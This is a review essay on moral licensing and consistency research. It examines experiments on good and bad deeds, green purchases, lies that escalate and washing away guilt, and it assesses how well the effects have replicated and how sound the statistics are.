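The writing task described earlier comes from *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009). Participants believed they were in a study of handwriting. They copied each of the nine words four times and thought about it for a few seconds before writing their story. Later they could pledge money to a charity. Those who had used the positive words pledged one fifth as much as those who had used the negative words.

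That figure compares the good group with the bad one, so it combines licensing with compensation. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* also gives the comparison between the good and neutral groups, where the licensing effect was d = 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 1.35. These data are compatible with both a very large licensing effect and none. The experiment had 46 participants, or 14 to 17 per group, so a difference had to reach roughly d = 0.75 to be statistically significant.

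In another experiment, participants imagined managing a factory. All the manufacturers in the industry had agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and participants decided how long to run theirs. Those who had written the positive stories chose to run the filters less than the neutral group (d = 0.59), but again the confidence interval included zero.

Sachdeva and colleagues also tested whether the words alone could explain the result. Some participants wrote about someone they knew instead of themselves, and for them it made no difference whether the words were positive or negative. This is some evidence that the self-concept is involved, although the experiment had no neutral group.

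Karl Aquino and colleagues used much the same writing task in *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior* (2009) and found the opposite. Their participants wrote a story using morally loaded words and then decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Writing the moral story encouraged people to contribute. Aquino and colleagues argued that the task brings a person's moral identity to mind, and that its effect depends on how central morality already is to that person. They interpreted their results as people living up to their values, while the other team interpreted its results as people using up moral credit.

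Experiments on recalled deeds conflict in the same way. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan asked people to recall a moral act, an immoral act or something neutral. Those who recalled a moral act reported less willingness to donate blood, volunteer or give to charity than the neutral group. In a second study, people who recalled a moral act cheated more on a math task than people who recalled an immoral one, but that comparison again lacks a neutral baseline. Young, Chakroff and Tom (2012) asked people to recall good deeds, bad deeds or recent conversations and then offered them a chance to donate. People who recalled good deeds showed positive consistency, giving nearly twice as much as either of the other groups.

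Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar's 2006 experiments, which Merritt and colleagues also review, required even less of people. In one, participants earned $2 for imagining various activities and could then donate some of it. Those who had imagined agreeing to help another student for a few hours donated less than the control group. In other experiments, participants imagined doing something altruistic, such as volunteering, and then made a hypothetical choice between a luxury, such as designer jeans, and a necessity, such as a vacuum cleaner. They chose the luxury more often than the control group did.

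Khan and Dhar attribute this to a boost in the moral self-concept, since people who had imagined the good deed agreed more with statements such as "I am compassionate." But buying jeans isn't clearly wrong, and people who have just imagined volunteering might simply want a treat.

Other researchers have stretched the idea further:

- In 2007, Khan and Dhar found that people were more likely to pick a lowbrow film over a highbrow one if they expected to choose again from the same list a week later. People offered a cookie or a low-fat yogurt showed the same pattern. Here the license came from a good choice that people had not yet made.
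- Tanner and Carlson asked people how likely they would be to donate blood in an ideal world. People who had answered this gave much lower estimates for the real world than people who were asked only about the real world.

The lower estimates for blood donation, like other reported intentions, may reflect greater honesty rather than less generosity. People asked only for a real-world estimate gave about the same answer as others gave for an ideal world, so people may normally give a flattering answer unless they have already had a chance to give one.

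The variety of these measures also creates a statistical problem. Researchers who can count a rating, a pledge, a film or a snack as the target behavior have many chances to find a difference. When there is no real effect, an experimenter who tries three unrelated measures has about a 14 percent chance of at least one significant result, compared with 5 percent for a single measure. Few of the early researchers registered their measures in advance, though that does not prove that any of them took advantage of this flexibility.

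### Green purchases and cheating

*Do Green Products Make Us Better People?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010) offers the clearest case of licensing from one domain to another. Participants shopped from a selection of either mostly environmentally friendly products or mostly conventional ones. They then did an unrelated task in which they could earn more by giving answers they knew to be wrong, and they paid themselves out of the experimenter's money. Those who had shopped from the mostly green selection gave more false answers and took more money than they had earned.

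The target behavior here is a much better measure than a rating or an imagined purchase. Taking unearned money is plainly dishonest and unrelated to the environment, so moral credentials can't easily explain the result, though moral credits can.

Mazar and Zhong also found that people who merely looked at green products behaved more altruistically afterward than people who looked at conventional ones, while people who bought green products behaved less altruistically than those who bought conventional ones. If thinking about the environment explained the results, looking and buying should have changed behavior in the same direction. A natural conclusion is that the license comes from buying the products.

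The experimenters steered people toward green products by offering them little else, and did not assess anyone's environmental values. People who care enough to seek such products out might respond quite differently, so the experiment doesn't show that people who choose green products in ordinary life are less honest than others. Cornelissen and colleagues quote a newspaper that mistakenly reported in a headline that "ethical consumers" were more likely to steal.

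### From small requests to large ones

Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door study, *Compliance Without Pressure*, is the best-known demonstration of consistency. Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them to answer a few questions about the household soaps they used. A few days later they made a much larger request, to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to list all her household products. About 53 percent of those who had answered the earlier questions agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who had not been contacted before, with 36 women in each group.

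The second experiment had more moral content. Researchers went door to door asking people to put up a three-inch sign about safe driving, or to do something else small, such as signing a petition to keep California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of the people who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. Nearly half agreed even when the small request had involved a different issue and a different task.

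Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. A different person made the second request, which supports this to some extent, because people were not just trying to look consistent to someone who had seen them agree before. Monin and Miller cite this change of requester as a model for their own use of two experimenters. In *Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, Cameron, Wilks and Nielsen (2021) write that similar effects appear in children from about age five, especially when an adult connects the child's earlier behavior to a trait, as in "you're a very helpful person."

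These effects are larger than most of the licensing effects, and the first acts were real, though answering questions about soap is barely a good deed. But people who receive a direct request have to refuse another person, whereas people in a licensing study who choose how much of a bonus to donate can quietly keep the money. The requests also often concern the same cause, and people may infer from the first one that the cause is important, that such requests are normal in their neighborhood, or that saying yes isn't much trouble. They could draw any of these conclusions without feeling more moral.

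### Experiments designed to produce both results

When one laboratory finds licensing and another finds consistency, there are too many possible explanations for the difference. Three teams therefore tried to produce both effects in the same experiment by changing a single feature.

Conway and Peetz varied how people thought about their past acts. As described earlier, they found balancing after recent or concrete memories and consistency after distant or abstract ones, though the balancing result has not held up well. One of their three studies confirmed that the pattern was specific to moral self-perceptions. This matters because remembering any recent event, moral or not, may put people in a different frame of mind from remembering an old one.

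Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012), in *Paying to Be Nice*, varied whether the first good act cost participants money. Some participants attached their name to a donation that someone else paid for, and others gave up their own money. According to Scientific American's *A Moral Paradox*, the free donation produced licensing, while giving up their own money led people to behave better afterward. Gneezy and colleagues' explanation is that people learn more about who they are from a deed that requires sacrifice, like Maria's month of Saturdays in the shelter, than from one that requires none.

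One difficulty with this explanation is that Gneezy and colleagues required participants to make the donation they were assigned, as Heger points out in *Altruism begets altruism*. A person who has no choice learns nothing about their own generosity, so self-perception theory doesn't predict that they will be more honest later. Perhaps participants ignored the lack of choice and took credit for the donation anyway. Heger also suggests that paying for a donation may simply keep generosity in mind.

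Licensing may also depend on how much effort the next good act takes. National Geographic's *Our Moral Thermostat* reports Sachdeva's view that licensing fades as good acts such as recycling become habits, because they then take less effort. Her explanation is about how tempting it is to stop, while Gneezy and colleagues focus on what people learn from having started. Both could be right, but a study that varies only the cost of the first act can't test them together.

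*Rules or Consequences?* contains the most complete set of results. In the first experiment, Cornelissen and colleagues asked 86 students whether it was right to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. They classified the 48 who approved as focused on outcomes and the other 38 as focused on rules. Each student then recalled something ethical or unethical they had done, and divided ten 50-cent coins between themselves and another student.

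Students who differ on the trolley problem may differ in other ways, so in the next two experiments the researchers randomly assigned students to focus on outcomes or rules. Each student recalled an ethical or unethical act. Some recalled an act that was right or wrong because of whom it helped or hurt, and others recalled one that was right or wrong because it followed or broke a rule. The second experiment (107 students) used the coins again. In the third (135 students), students had four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10, reported their own scores for payment, and threw their worksheets into a recycling bin. The researchers later retrieved the worksheets to see how much each student had exaggerated.

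| Experiment and measure | Focus | After recalling an ethical act | After recalling an unethical act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: coins given away | Outcomes | 2.37 | 3.71 |
| 1: coins given away | Rules | 3.18 | 1.76 |
| 2: coins given away | Outcomes | 1.86 | 3.47 |
| 2: coins given away | Rules | 3.20 | 1.91 |
| 3: puzzles falsely claimed | Outcomes | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| 3: puzzles falsely claimed | Rules | 1.00 | 2.23 |

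The effect reverses direction each time the focus changes. Few findings in this literature look so orderly. The third experiment extends the pattern from generosity to cheating.

But the first experiment had no neutral group. In the other two, students in a neutral group described a typical Friday, and none of the four experimental groups differed significantly from them in either experiment. Cornelissen and colleagues then dropped the neutral group and compared people who recalled good acts with people who recalled bad ones. Their results are evidence that the focus changes the gap between these two sets of people, but they don't establish licensing or positive consistency.

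The results are also a little too consistent. Each row of the table compares two groups of roughly 20 to 27 people, and the six p-values range from about .01 to .05, with most near the cutoff for significance. If the real effects were exactly as large as the observed ones, each comparison would have had a 50 to 75 percent chance of reaching significance, and the chance of all six doing so would have been only about 3 percent. The researchers may have been lucky, or they may have analyzed the data in ways that happened to favor their prediction. A replication by another team with several times as many people would be much more informative than a fourth experiment of the same size.

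### Good deeds that people hardly chose

Adults come to these experiments with years of experience of feeling virtuous or guilty. Cameron and colleagues looked for balancing in children aged four and five, and registered their methods beforehand. A child and a puppet each played games to win stickers. In the last game, the puppet was missing two puzzle pieces and became upset. Some children had two spare pieces, and 94 percent of them helped. Others could help only by giving up pieces of their own and losing a sticker, and 80 percent of them did not help. In the control group, the puppet had all its pieces.

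Each child then played a throwing game alone for up to five minutes, in which harder throws earned more stickers. The rule was to stay behind a line, and the researchers watched through a one-way mirror. Of the 96 children in the final sample, 82 percent cheated at least once. Children who had helped and children who had not both cheated 11.4 times on average, and the control group cheated 13.3 times. The differences were not significant.

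With 32 children per group and such varied behavior, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It may also have failed to make the children feel good or bad. They gave up nothing by helping, and some commented that they seemed to have the puppet's pieces by mistake, as if they were correcting an error. The researchers also excluded children who didn't behave as expected, which removed the most generous fifth of the group that was supposed to refuse and undid some of the benefit of random assignment. Cameron and colleagues cite only one earlier study of licensing in children, in which Tasimi and Young had six- to eight-year-olds recall a good, bad or neutral deed. Those who recalled a good deed were the most generous afterward.

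A default option can also produce good deeds that people barely choose. In *Nudge for Good?*, Ghesla, Grieder and Schmitz (2019) gave students in Zurich 100 points, worth real money, and let them donate any amount to a charity. The donation box was blank for one group and already contained all 100 points for the other two. One of these two groups could change the amount with a click, while the other first had to move 48 on-screen sliders into position. Average donations were 27 points with no default, 34 when the default was easy to change and 59 when it was laborious to change.

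After a short intelligence test, everyone divided another 200 points between themselves and a stranger. People with the laborious default gave the stranger 41 points, compared with 40 after the easy default and 36 after none, and the differences were not significant. Licensing would predict that the laborious-default group gave the least, because they had donated the most earlier. With nearly 130 people in each of these groups, the experiment was far larger than most in this field. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the laborious default, compared with no default, runs from about 5 points less to 15 points more, so a licensing effect larger than about 0.12 standard deviations is unlikely.

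This result mainly concerns whether donating a larger amount licenses selfishness, because three-quarters of the people with no default also donated something. To test whether giving at all has an effect, Ghesla and colleagues included people who made no donation decision but received the same amount of money as a matched donor kept. The 50 people matched to the laborious default gave the stranger 51 points, ten more than the donors did. The difference fits licensing, but it could easily be due to chance (p = .17) and did not hold up when the researchers analyzed all 678 participants together and adjusted for income.

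## Laboratory experiments that begin with a bad act

Researchers can hardly order people to do wrong, so experiments on bad acts usually involve a compromise. Some researchers ask people to recall a bad deed or copy out an account of one. They can then assign people at random, but nobody does anything wrong in the laboratory. Others give everyone a chance to lie for money and watch what the liars do next. The wrongdoing is then real, but people choose whether to lie, so they are not randomly assigned to the two groups.

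Dishonesty research also has a poor record of reliability. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that a low proportion would replicate. In 11 of the 61 articles that reported several results, the results looked too good to be true because they varied less than expected from chance alone.

Journals have retracted several well-known papers. One, from 2012, claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments that failed to find the effect, although the team included five of the original authors. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. In 2023, *Psychological Science* retracted two papers that therefore can't count as evidence about what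 follows a bad act. One reported that cheating makes people more creative, and the other that people who recall behaving inauthentically feel less moral and then want to clean themselves and help others.

### Helping and giving after a bad act

Recalling a bad deed seems to make people want to do better. In *Striving for the Moral Self* (Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan, 2011), people who recalled their own immoral behavior reported more participation in moral activities and stronger intentions to help than people who recalled their own moral behavior. Recalling somebody else's behavior had no such effect, so the result doesn't come simply from thinking about immorality. The researchers explain it with self-completion theory, which holds that people who want to be a certain kind of person look for ways to prove they are when something casts doubt on it.

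These are self-reports, though, and someone who has just described a bad deed may want to look better on a questionnaire. The comparison group had recalled good deeds, so licensing in that group may explain at least part of the gap.

Experiments with a neutral group and real money give mixed results. The online study of 940 people found compensation, but in the replication of Conway and Peetz's experiment, people gave less after recalling a bad deed than after recalling a good one. Ferguson and colleagues pooled the experiments and found modest compensation when the target behavior was good (g = 0.27) and no reliable negative consistency anywhere.

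In the experiments Gneezy, Imas and Madarasz (2012) report in *Conscience Accounting*, people had a real opportunity to act unethically and could later donate to charity. Those who had acted unethically were more likely to donate than those who hadn't.

Participants chose whether to act unethically, so this comparison doesn't prove that the bad act caused the giving. People who behave badly for money are probably not unusually generous, so self-selection might be expected to reduce giving in the unethical group. But that group may have given more because it had more money to give.

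The timing of donations provides better evidence. People donated more often when the opportunity came soon after the unethical choice than when it came later. This fits the guilt theory, because guilt fades. It fits the moral credits theory less well, because the basic theory implies that a moral deficit should last until the person makes up for it.

The 2014 version of *Conscience Accounting* also reports that people who knew in advance that they would have a chance to donate behaved more unethically than people who didn't know. Expecting to make amends may make the bad act easier. If so, the later donation is a poor measure of how much good their guilt has done.

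Krpan and colleagues call this backward effect a "spillunder". They spent two years looking for examples and found only eight articles. In one, people who expected to take part in a fundraiser or give blood were more likely to discriminate by race when choosing a job candidate.

### Washing away a bad deed

People might also relieve their guilt without helping anyone. In 2006, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported that threats to people's moral purity made them want to wash, which they called the Macbeth effect, after Lady Macbeth's attempts to scrub imaginary blood from her hands. Earp, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *Out, Damned Spot*, describe three of the experiments:

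- People who copied out a story about an unethical deed rated cleaning products as more desirable than people who copied out an ethical version.
- People who recalled an unethical deed of their own were more likely to choose an antiseptic wipe over a pen as a gift.
- People who washed their hands after recalling an unethical deed were less likely to volunteer to help a "desperate graduate student".

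Only the last of these experiments measures moral compensation. If people no longer want to help after washing, then they had wanted to help in order to feel clean again, and washing had already given them that feeling.

Earp and colleagues had accepted the effect and wanted to extend it to organic food and self-control. When their pilot study failed to reproduce the basic result, they decided to repeat the story-copying experiment properly. The original had 27 participants and an effect of d = 1.08. With so few people, an effect had to be about 0.8 or larger to be statistically significant.

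The narrator of the story is a junior partner at a law firm who finds a document that a rival urgently needs. In one version the narrator shreds it, and in the other leaves it on the rival's desk. Participants then rated ten products, including soap, toothpaste, batteries and a candy bar, from 1 to 7. Earp and colleagues obtained the original materials from Zhong and ran the experiment in three countries.

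| Sample | Participants recruited | Average rating of cleaning products after the ethical story | After the unethical story | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British students | 153 | 3.09 | 3.08 | .97 |
| Americans online | 156 | 4.23 | 4.41 | .43 |
| Indians online | 286 | 5.46 | 5.25 | .07 |

None of the differences was significant, and the largest was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The American and Indian participants retyped the story and corrected its punctuation instead of copying it by hand, which may have changed how it affected them. The British students copied it by hand, as in the original study, and their ratings were almost identical between conditions.

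Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the same experiment with about 7,000 people across many laboratories and again found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins*, an entry in a database of replications, also records a failed replication by a Spanish team that repeated all four original experiments. That team's samples were small, so its results are weak evidence by themselves.

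The hand-washing experiment has a more mixed record than the story-copying one. Earp and colleagues cite a failed attempt from 2009, which used somewhat different materials, and a successful one from 2013, which included people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Neither settles whether washing reduces the wish to make amends. The big replications leave little reason to think that copying a story about a shredded document makes people want soap, but they didn't test the hand-washing experiment.

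### Small lies that grow

Descriptions of fraud often suggest that small deceptions grow into large ones, which we would not expect if people compensated for every bad act. The best-known laboratory evidence of this escalation comes from an experiment that Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues published in 2016.

Participants looked at pictures of jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. The researchers varied who would profit from a wrong estimate. They measured how much people exaggerated when it paid to do so by comparing those estimates with the ones people gave when honesty paid best.

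Among 55 people, exaggeration grew over 60 rounds when it benefited the adviser, whether it hurt the partner or helped them too. It didn't grow when it helped the partner at the adviser's expense. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that benefited only the adviser and lies that benefited only the partner started at similar levels, but only the self-serving lies grew. Tiredness and drifting guesses are unlikely explanations, since they should have affected both kinds of lie.

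The researchers also scanned 25 people's brains during the task, focusing mainly on the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events. Its response to a self-serving lie of a given size weakened over time, and a larger drop in response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in the size of the lie after that. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, Sharot compares this to cheating on taxes. The first time, people feel bad, which holds them back, but by the next time they have adapted and might lie more.

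This process is called habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. It is a plausible explanation of the results, but the scans show only a correlation between the weaker response and the larger lies. The amygdala also responds to many things besides guilt. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the findings needed replication in a larger sample.

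Whether cheating escalates seems to depend on how people are paid. Garrett and colleagues paid participants for one round chosen at random. In a 2015 study, Daniel Effron and colleagues paid people for all 20 rounds of a task and found no steady increase in cheating. People cheated most when they knew it was their last chance, apparently because they didn't want to regret missing it.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, compared the two payment schemes in one experiment. They had 76 Chinese students roll a virtual die 20 times and write down each result, with higher numbers earning more. The students believed nobody could check their reports. Lying became more common as the task went on among students paid for one random round, but it rose and then fell among those paid for every round.

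The exact shape of these trends is less certain than the difference between them. Wu and colleagues forced their curves to start from zero lies at "round 0", before anyone could lie. For the group paid every round, they fitted a type of curve that would rise and then fall even if the true rate of lying had been constant. A separate analysis without this restriction still found that the pattern over time differed between the groups (p < .001).

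In a further experiment with 130 students, all paid for every round, lying continued to rise among those who were dissatisfied with their pay but not among those who were satisfied. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a similar hint from its first experiment, which paid people for all their correct trials and found a slight downward trend in dishonesty. Habituation alone doesn't explain why the payment scheme matters so much. Perhaps people get used to lying but lose interest in it once they have earned enough.

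An excuse for the first lie may also make later ones easier. *A Spillover Effect of Altruistic Cheating* (2025) reports that cheating for someone else's benefit led to further dishonesty. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the altruistic justification after the cheating. If people had simply grown used to cheating, removing the excuse afterward should have made little difference. The result fits moral credentials better, because the good cause had let people keep thinking of themselves as honest.

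### Why repeating a lie is a different case

Lying 60 times in one task differs from lying once and then deciding whether to help a stranger. In the penny-jar experiment, the researchers compared people's later lies with their own earlier ones rather than with the behavior of a control group that hadn't lied. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the first lie changed people or they gradually learned that nobody would catch them.

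In a two-round game reported in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, 85 percent of participants deceived another player in the first round, and 68 percent of these sent exactly the same message in the second. Everyone who had been honest in the first round stayed honest. This pattern is consistent with strong negative consistency, but it would also appear if the first round had no effect and people differed in how honest they were. The paper counts an equally deceptive second message as escalation, although the deception hasn't grown.

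Repetition also gives people practice at a particular act. They may feel less uneasy about exaggerating the value of a jar without feeling any differently about stealing or refusing to help, so their self-concept need not change. The distinction between practice and a changed self-concept will also matter for language models, because training one on bad examples repeats a similar act many times.

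Escalation and compensation could therefore occur in the same person. Someone might tell larger and larger lies throughout a game, feel guilty when it ends, and give part of the winnings to charity. Whether researchers found a slippery slope or moral cleansing would depend on whether they measured only the lies or only the donation.

### Gradual and sudden temptation

Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by randomly varying how quickly temptation increases. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarizes four such experiments by David Welsh and colleagues (2015). Rewards or opportunities for cheating increased gradually for some participants and suddenly for others. Both groups had the same incentives by the final round, but participants in the gradual group cheated more.

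If rewards rise from one round to the next, cheating may increase only because people cheat more for larger rewards. Comparing the groups in the identical final round removes this explanation, because the reward is the same and only the earlier rounds differ.

Welsh and colleagues attribute the result to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse their own bad behavior. A small wrong is easier to excuse, and each excuse makes the next small wrong seem acceptable. Participants in the gradual group agreed more with such excuses just before the final round. Reeck and Ariely (2025) explain in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* that the effect weakened when participants first wrote about an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. This suggests that a small wrong doesn't always lead to serious ones.

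In 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported four experiments in which participants competed for a contract and could gain an unfair advantage by bribing a public official. Participants were more likely to offer a large bribe when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first engaged in a smaller form of corruption. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so payoffs couldn't explain the difference.

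One possible explanation is that people have to excuse a single large bribe only once. Someone who reaches it in stages has to decide to do wrong twice, and the first decision may serve as a warning. In the cheating experiments, people repeated much the same act, so the next step hardly felt like a new decision. An experiment could test this by varying the number of decisions while keeping the task and payoffs the same. For now, the results don't support a general rule that people are easier to corrupt gradually than all at once.

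### Does one lapse end all restraint?

A stronger claim is that after one lapse people give up trying to behave well. The idea comes from research on dieting, where psychologists call it the "what-the-hell effect". In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave students no milkshake, one milkshake or two, then asked them to taste ice cream and eat as much as they liked. Students who didn't usually restrict their eating ate less ice cream after a milkshake, but those who did restrict it ate more, as though the milkshake had already ruined their diet.

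This explanation depends on a goal that a single lapse can spoil. A dieter with a daily limit may see no point in restraint once over it, and can start again tomorrow. Krpan and colleagues cite another experiment in which this kind of boundary mattered: people who restrict their eating ate more cookies because they expected to begin a diet right after the experiment. Honesty doesn't usually work like this, because each new lie can harm someone, whatever the liar did earlier that day. But a person who values an unbroken record of honesty might still react like the dieter.

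Reeck and Ariely's experiments are the closest moral test. Participants saw a pattern of dots for one second and had to indicate which side of the screen had more. In the first experiment, with 36 students, choosing one side always paid 5 cents and choosing the other always paid half a cent, whether or not the answer was correct. When the correct side was the lower-paying one, students chose the higher-paying side 9 percent of the time during practice trials and 51 percent of the time when money was involved.

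Some students eventually stopped giving the less profitable answer. Reeck and Ariely call this "continuous cheating" and defined continuous cheaters as students who chose the better-paid side throughout the last tenth of the tempting trials. In the first experiment, 53 percent of students met this definition, compared with 19 percent of the 78 students in the second. Continuous cheaters answered faster once they had started, which suggests that they no longer looked carefully at the dots.

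The measure covers only about five tempting trials in the first experiment. A student who lied on 90 percent of such trials throughout would meet its criterion roughly half the time without having changed. A few participants in the later experiments cheated continuously from the first trial, so they had no earlier restraint to abandon. The experiments also lacked a control group whose members were prevented from cheating at first. They show that some people end up always choosing the profitable answer, but not that an initial lapse caused it.

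Students also returned to restraint quite easily. After the paid round in the second experiment, they could continue with unequal pay or switch to a scheme that paid 2.5 cents for either answer. Even an honest student would earn $3.20 under the unequal scheme and only $2.50 under the equal one. More than half of the students switched, including five of the 15 continuous cheaters. Those who switched no longer favored one side in their answers. This is expected once the incentive is gone, but the choice to switch suggests that some of the cheaters would have preferred not to face the temptation.

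In the third experiment, a small change to the screen made an even larger difference. Of the people who saw a running total of their earnings, 45 percent became continuous cheaters, compared with 10 percent of those who saw how often they had chosen each side. Each group had about 40 people. The difference suggests that the cheaters still cared about honesty, since otherwise a reminder of their answers should have had little effect on them.

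In the same experiment, continuous cheaters knew that their answers had been inaccurate and rated their own behavior as less ethical than other participants rated theirs. The experiment also gives some evidence on whether the lapse spread beyond the task. Continuous cheaters judged stealing office paper much as other participants did, but expected to feel less ashamed if they did it themselves. That difference was one of several comparisons and may have existed before the task.

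## Repeating the good-act experiments with larger samples

The experiments on good acts contradict one another, and most were too small to settle which results are real. The obvious remedy is direct replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment as exactly as they can, usually with more people and a plan registered in advance. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, and a registered plan leaves less room to search for a favorable analysis. A failed replication still doesn't prove the original result was a fluke, because the participants, the setting or the meaning of the materials may have changed.

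### Writing about one's own good qualities

In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the story-writing experiments. For the first two attempts, they brought Dutch students into a laboratory and gave them a translation of the original paper questionnaire. The experimenter didn't know which words each student had received. In the first attempt, 105 students wrote their stories and then pledged money to charity. In the second, 150 students decided how long to run the factory's pollution filters. Neither attempt found a significant difference between the groups.

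These two results are weaker than they look. The team chose the sample sizes to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the original results, but that calculation seems to apply to the overall difference among the positive, negative and neutral groups. The test for licensing compares only the positive and neutral groups. With about 35 students per group, the first attempt had a little over a 70 percent chance of detecting the original licensing effect of 0.62, and only about a 10 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

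The third attempt, the online study of 940 people that found compensation, is much more informative. If anything, the positive-word group gave slightly more than the neutral group, so a licensing effect on donations larger than about 0.13 is unlikely. The groups didn't differ on the factory question either. When the team combined the two original experiments with their three replications, the average licensing effect was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

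### Showing that one isn't prejudiced

Monin and Miller's experiment with sexist statements has the best replication record of any licensing study. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated it in *Many Labs 3* as one of ten tests at 20 universities in the United States and Canada. Most participants were students who did the tasks on a computer, with an experimenter present who ran two other tests in person. A smaller group took part online through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks.

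The analysis of this experiment covered 3,134 people. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers favor men, those who had judged the "most women" statements rated the cement company job at 4.44, and those who had judged the "some women" statements rated it at 4.31. The difference is highly statistically significant but small (d = 0.15).

The original figure of 0.87 exaggerates the drop because it applies only to men. For men and women together, the first task explained about 4.3 percent of the variation in answers in the original experiment and 0.5 percent in the replication, which is still a large drop. The replication also found no sign that men and women responded differently, so the original difference, which Monin and Miller attributed to the statements insulting the women, was probably noise.

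Only three of the 21 samples showed a statistically significant effect on their own. A real effect of 0.15 would produce about that many significant results in samples of this size, which averaged 135 people at the universities. Most of the laboratories would have concluded that there was no effect if they had worked alone.

However, this result may not be licensing. To keep the experiment short, the team left out the group that saw no statements, making it a donut design. Rejecting the "most" statements may have freed people to favor a man, which would be licensing. Or agreeing with a few of the "some" statements may have made people worry about looking sexist and answer the next question more carefully, which would be compensation. In the original experiment, the group that saw no statements fell between the other two. The large replication confirms that the two versions of the task have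 different effects, but without a group that saw no statements, we can't tell which version is responsible.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment, in which people first choose among five job applicants. They recruited 932 Americans online, about seven times the original sample. Their study was a registered report, which means reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and acceptance doesn't depend on the results. This largely removes publication bias. Chambers (2023), in *Revisiting moral licensing*, approved the plan after three rounds of review.

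Choosing a Black or female applicant had almost no effect on how people answered the question about race (d = 0.02 to 0.08, depending on which participants the analysis included). On the question about gender, people who had chosen such an applicant were less inclined to say that the next job suited a man. This effect was quite large (d = −0.38 to −0.50) and in the opposite direction to what licensing predicts.

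Daniel Effron, who worked on the study of Obama supporters, later helped test the same idea with female candidates. *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary*, by Giurge, Lin and Effron, reports two preregistered online experiments with American Democrats. The candidates and the prejudice were different from those in the Obama study, but the final question was the same one about the cement company.

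In the first experiment, 2,143 people either chose between Donald Trump and a Democrat, who was female for some and male for others, or made no choice. Nearly everyone given a choice picked the Democrat. People who had endorsed a woman then favored men for the job slightly less than people who had made no choice (d = −0.12), and about as much as people who had endorsed a male Democrat. A second experiment with 2,228 people produced the same small difference between those who had endorsed a woman and those who had made no choice.

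Giurge and colleagues advise caution about interpreting this as positive consistency, because they had not predicted the difference and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first experiment also casts doubt on that interpretation, because endorsing a man had the same effect as endorsing a woman. The lower ratings therefore probably had nothing to do with supporting women. Thinking about Trump, or about politics in general, might have been enough to lower them.

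### Recalled good deeds and green behavior

Conway and Peetz reported licensing after people recalled a recent good act. Rotella and Barclay (2020) ran the recall task online and found neither licensing nor compensation (*Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*).

The environmental studies have not replicated well either. *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (Urban, Bahník and Kohlová, 2019) reports three failed attempts to find an effect of green shopping on cheating, and Giurge and colleagues list that effect among the licensing results that have not proved robust. This was the clearest case of licensing from one domain to another, so the failure to replicate it matters more to the moral credits theory than another failed replication of a prejudice study would.

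Urban's group also tested for licensing in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021), a preregistered replication with 1,765 people online. Recalling past environmentally friendly behavior didn't reduce people's support for a green energy policy. Nor did it reduce their intention to behave in environmentally friendly ways, whatever their attitude to the environment.

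### A random sample of the literature

All these teams chose which experiment to repeat. Researchers repeat some experiments because they are influential and others because people doubt them. Convenience matters too, since Ebersole and colleagues needed tasks short enough to keep the whole session to half an hour. A few failures or successes among hand-picked experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the dozens that nobody has repeated.

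Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by using an empirical audit and review, a method O'Donnell and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works like a financial audit. To estimate how many of a company's invoices contain errors, an accountant checks a random sample rather than the ten that a competitor complains about or the ten that the company is proudest of. The share of the sample with errors is then an estimate of the share among all the invoices.

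The team started with 224 articles that were in Blanken and colleagues' meta-analysis or Mullen and Monin's review, or that had cited the meta-analysis. Two people read each article and kept only experiments that tried to induce licensing and could run online. This left about 110 studies from 53 papers. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 students in a doctoral seminar on open science. If a paper contained several suitable studies, they picked one at random.

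The draw was not perfectly random, because the team replaced studies that were impractical to repeat or whose reports lacked essential details. The team also took only one study per paper, so a study was less likely to be selected if its paper contained many. But neither critics nor defenders of licensing could choose which studies were repeated.

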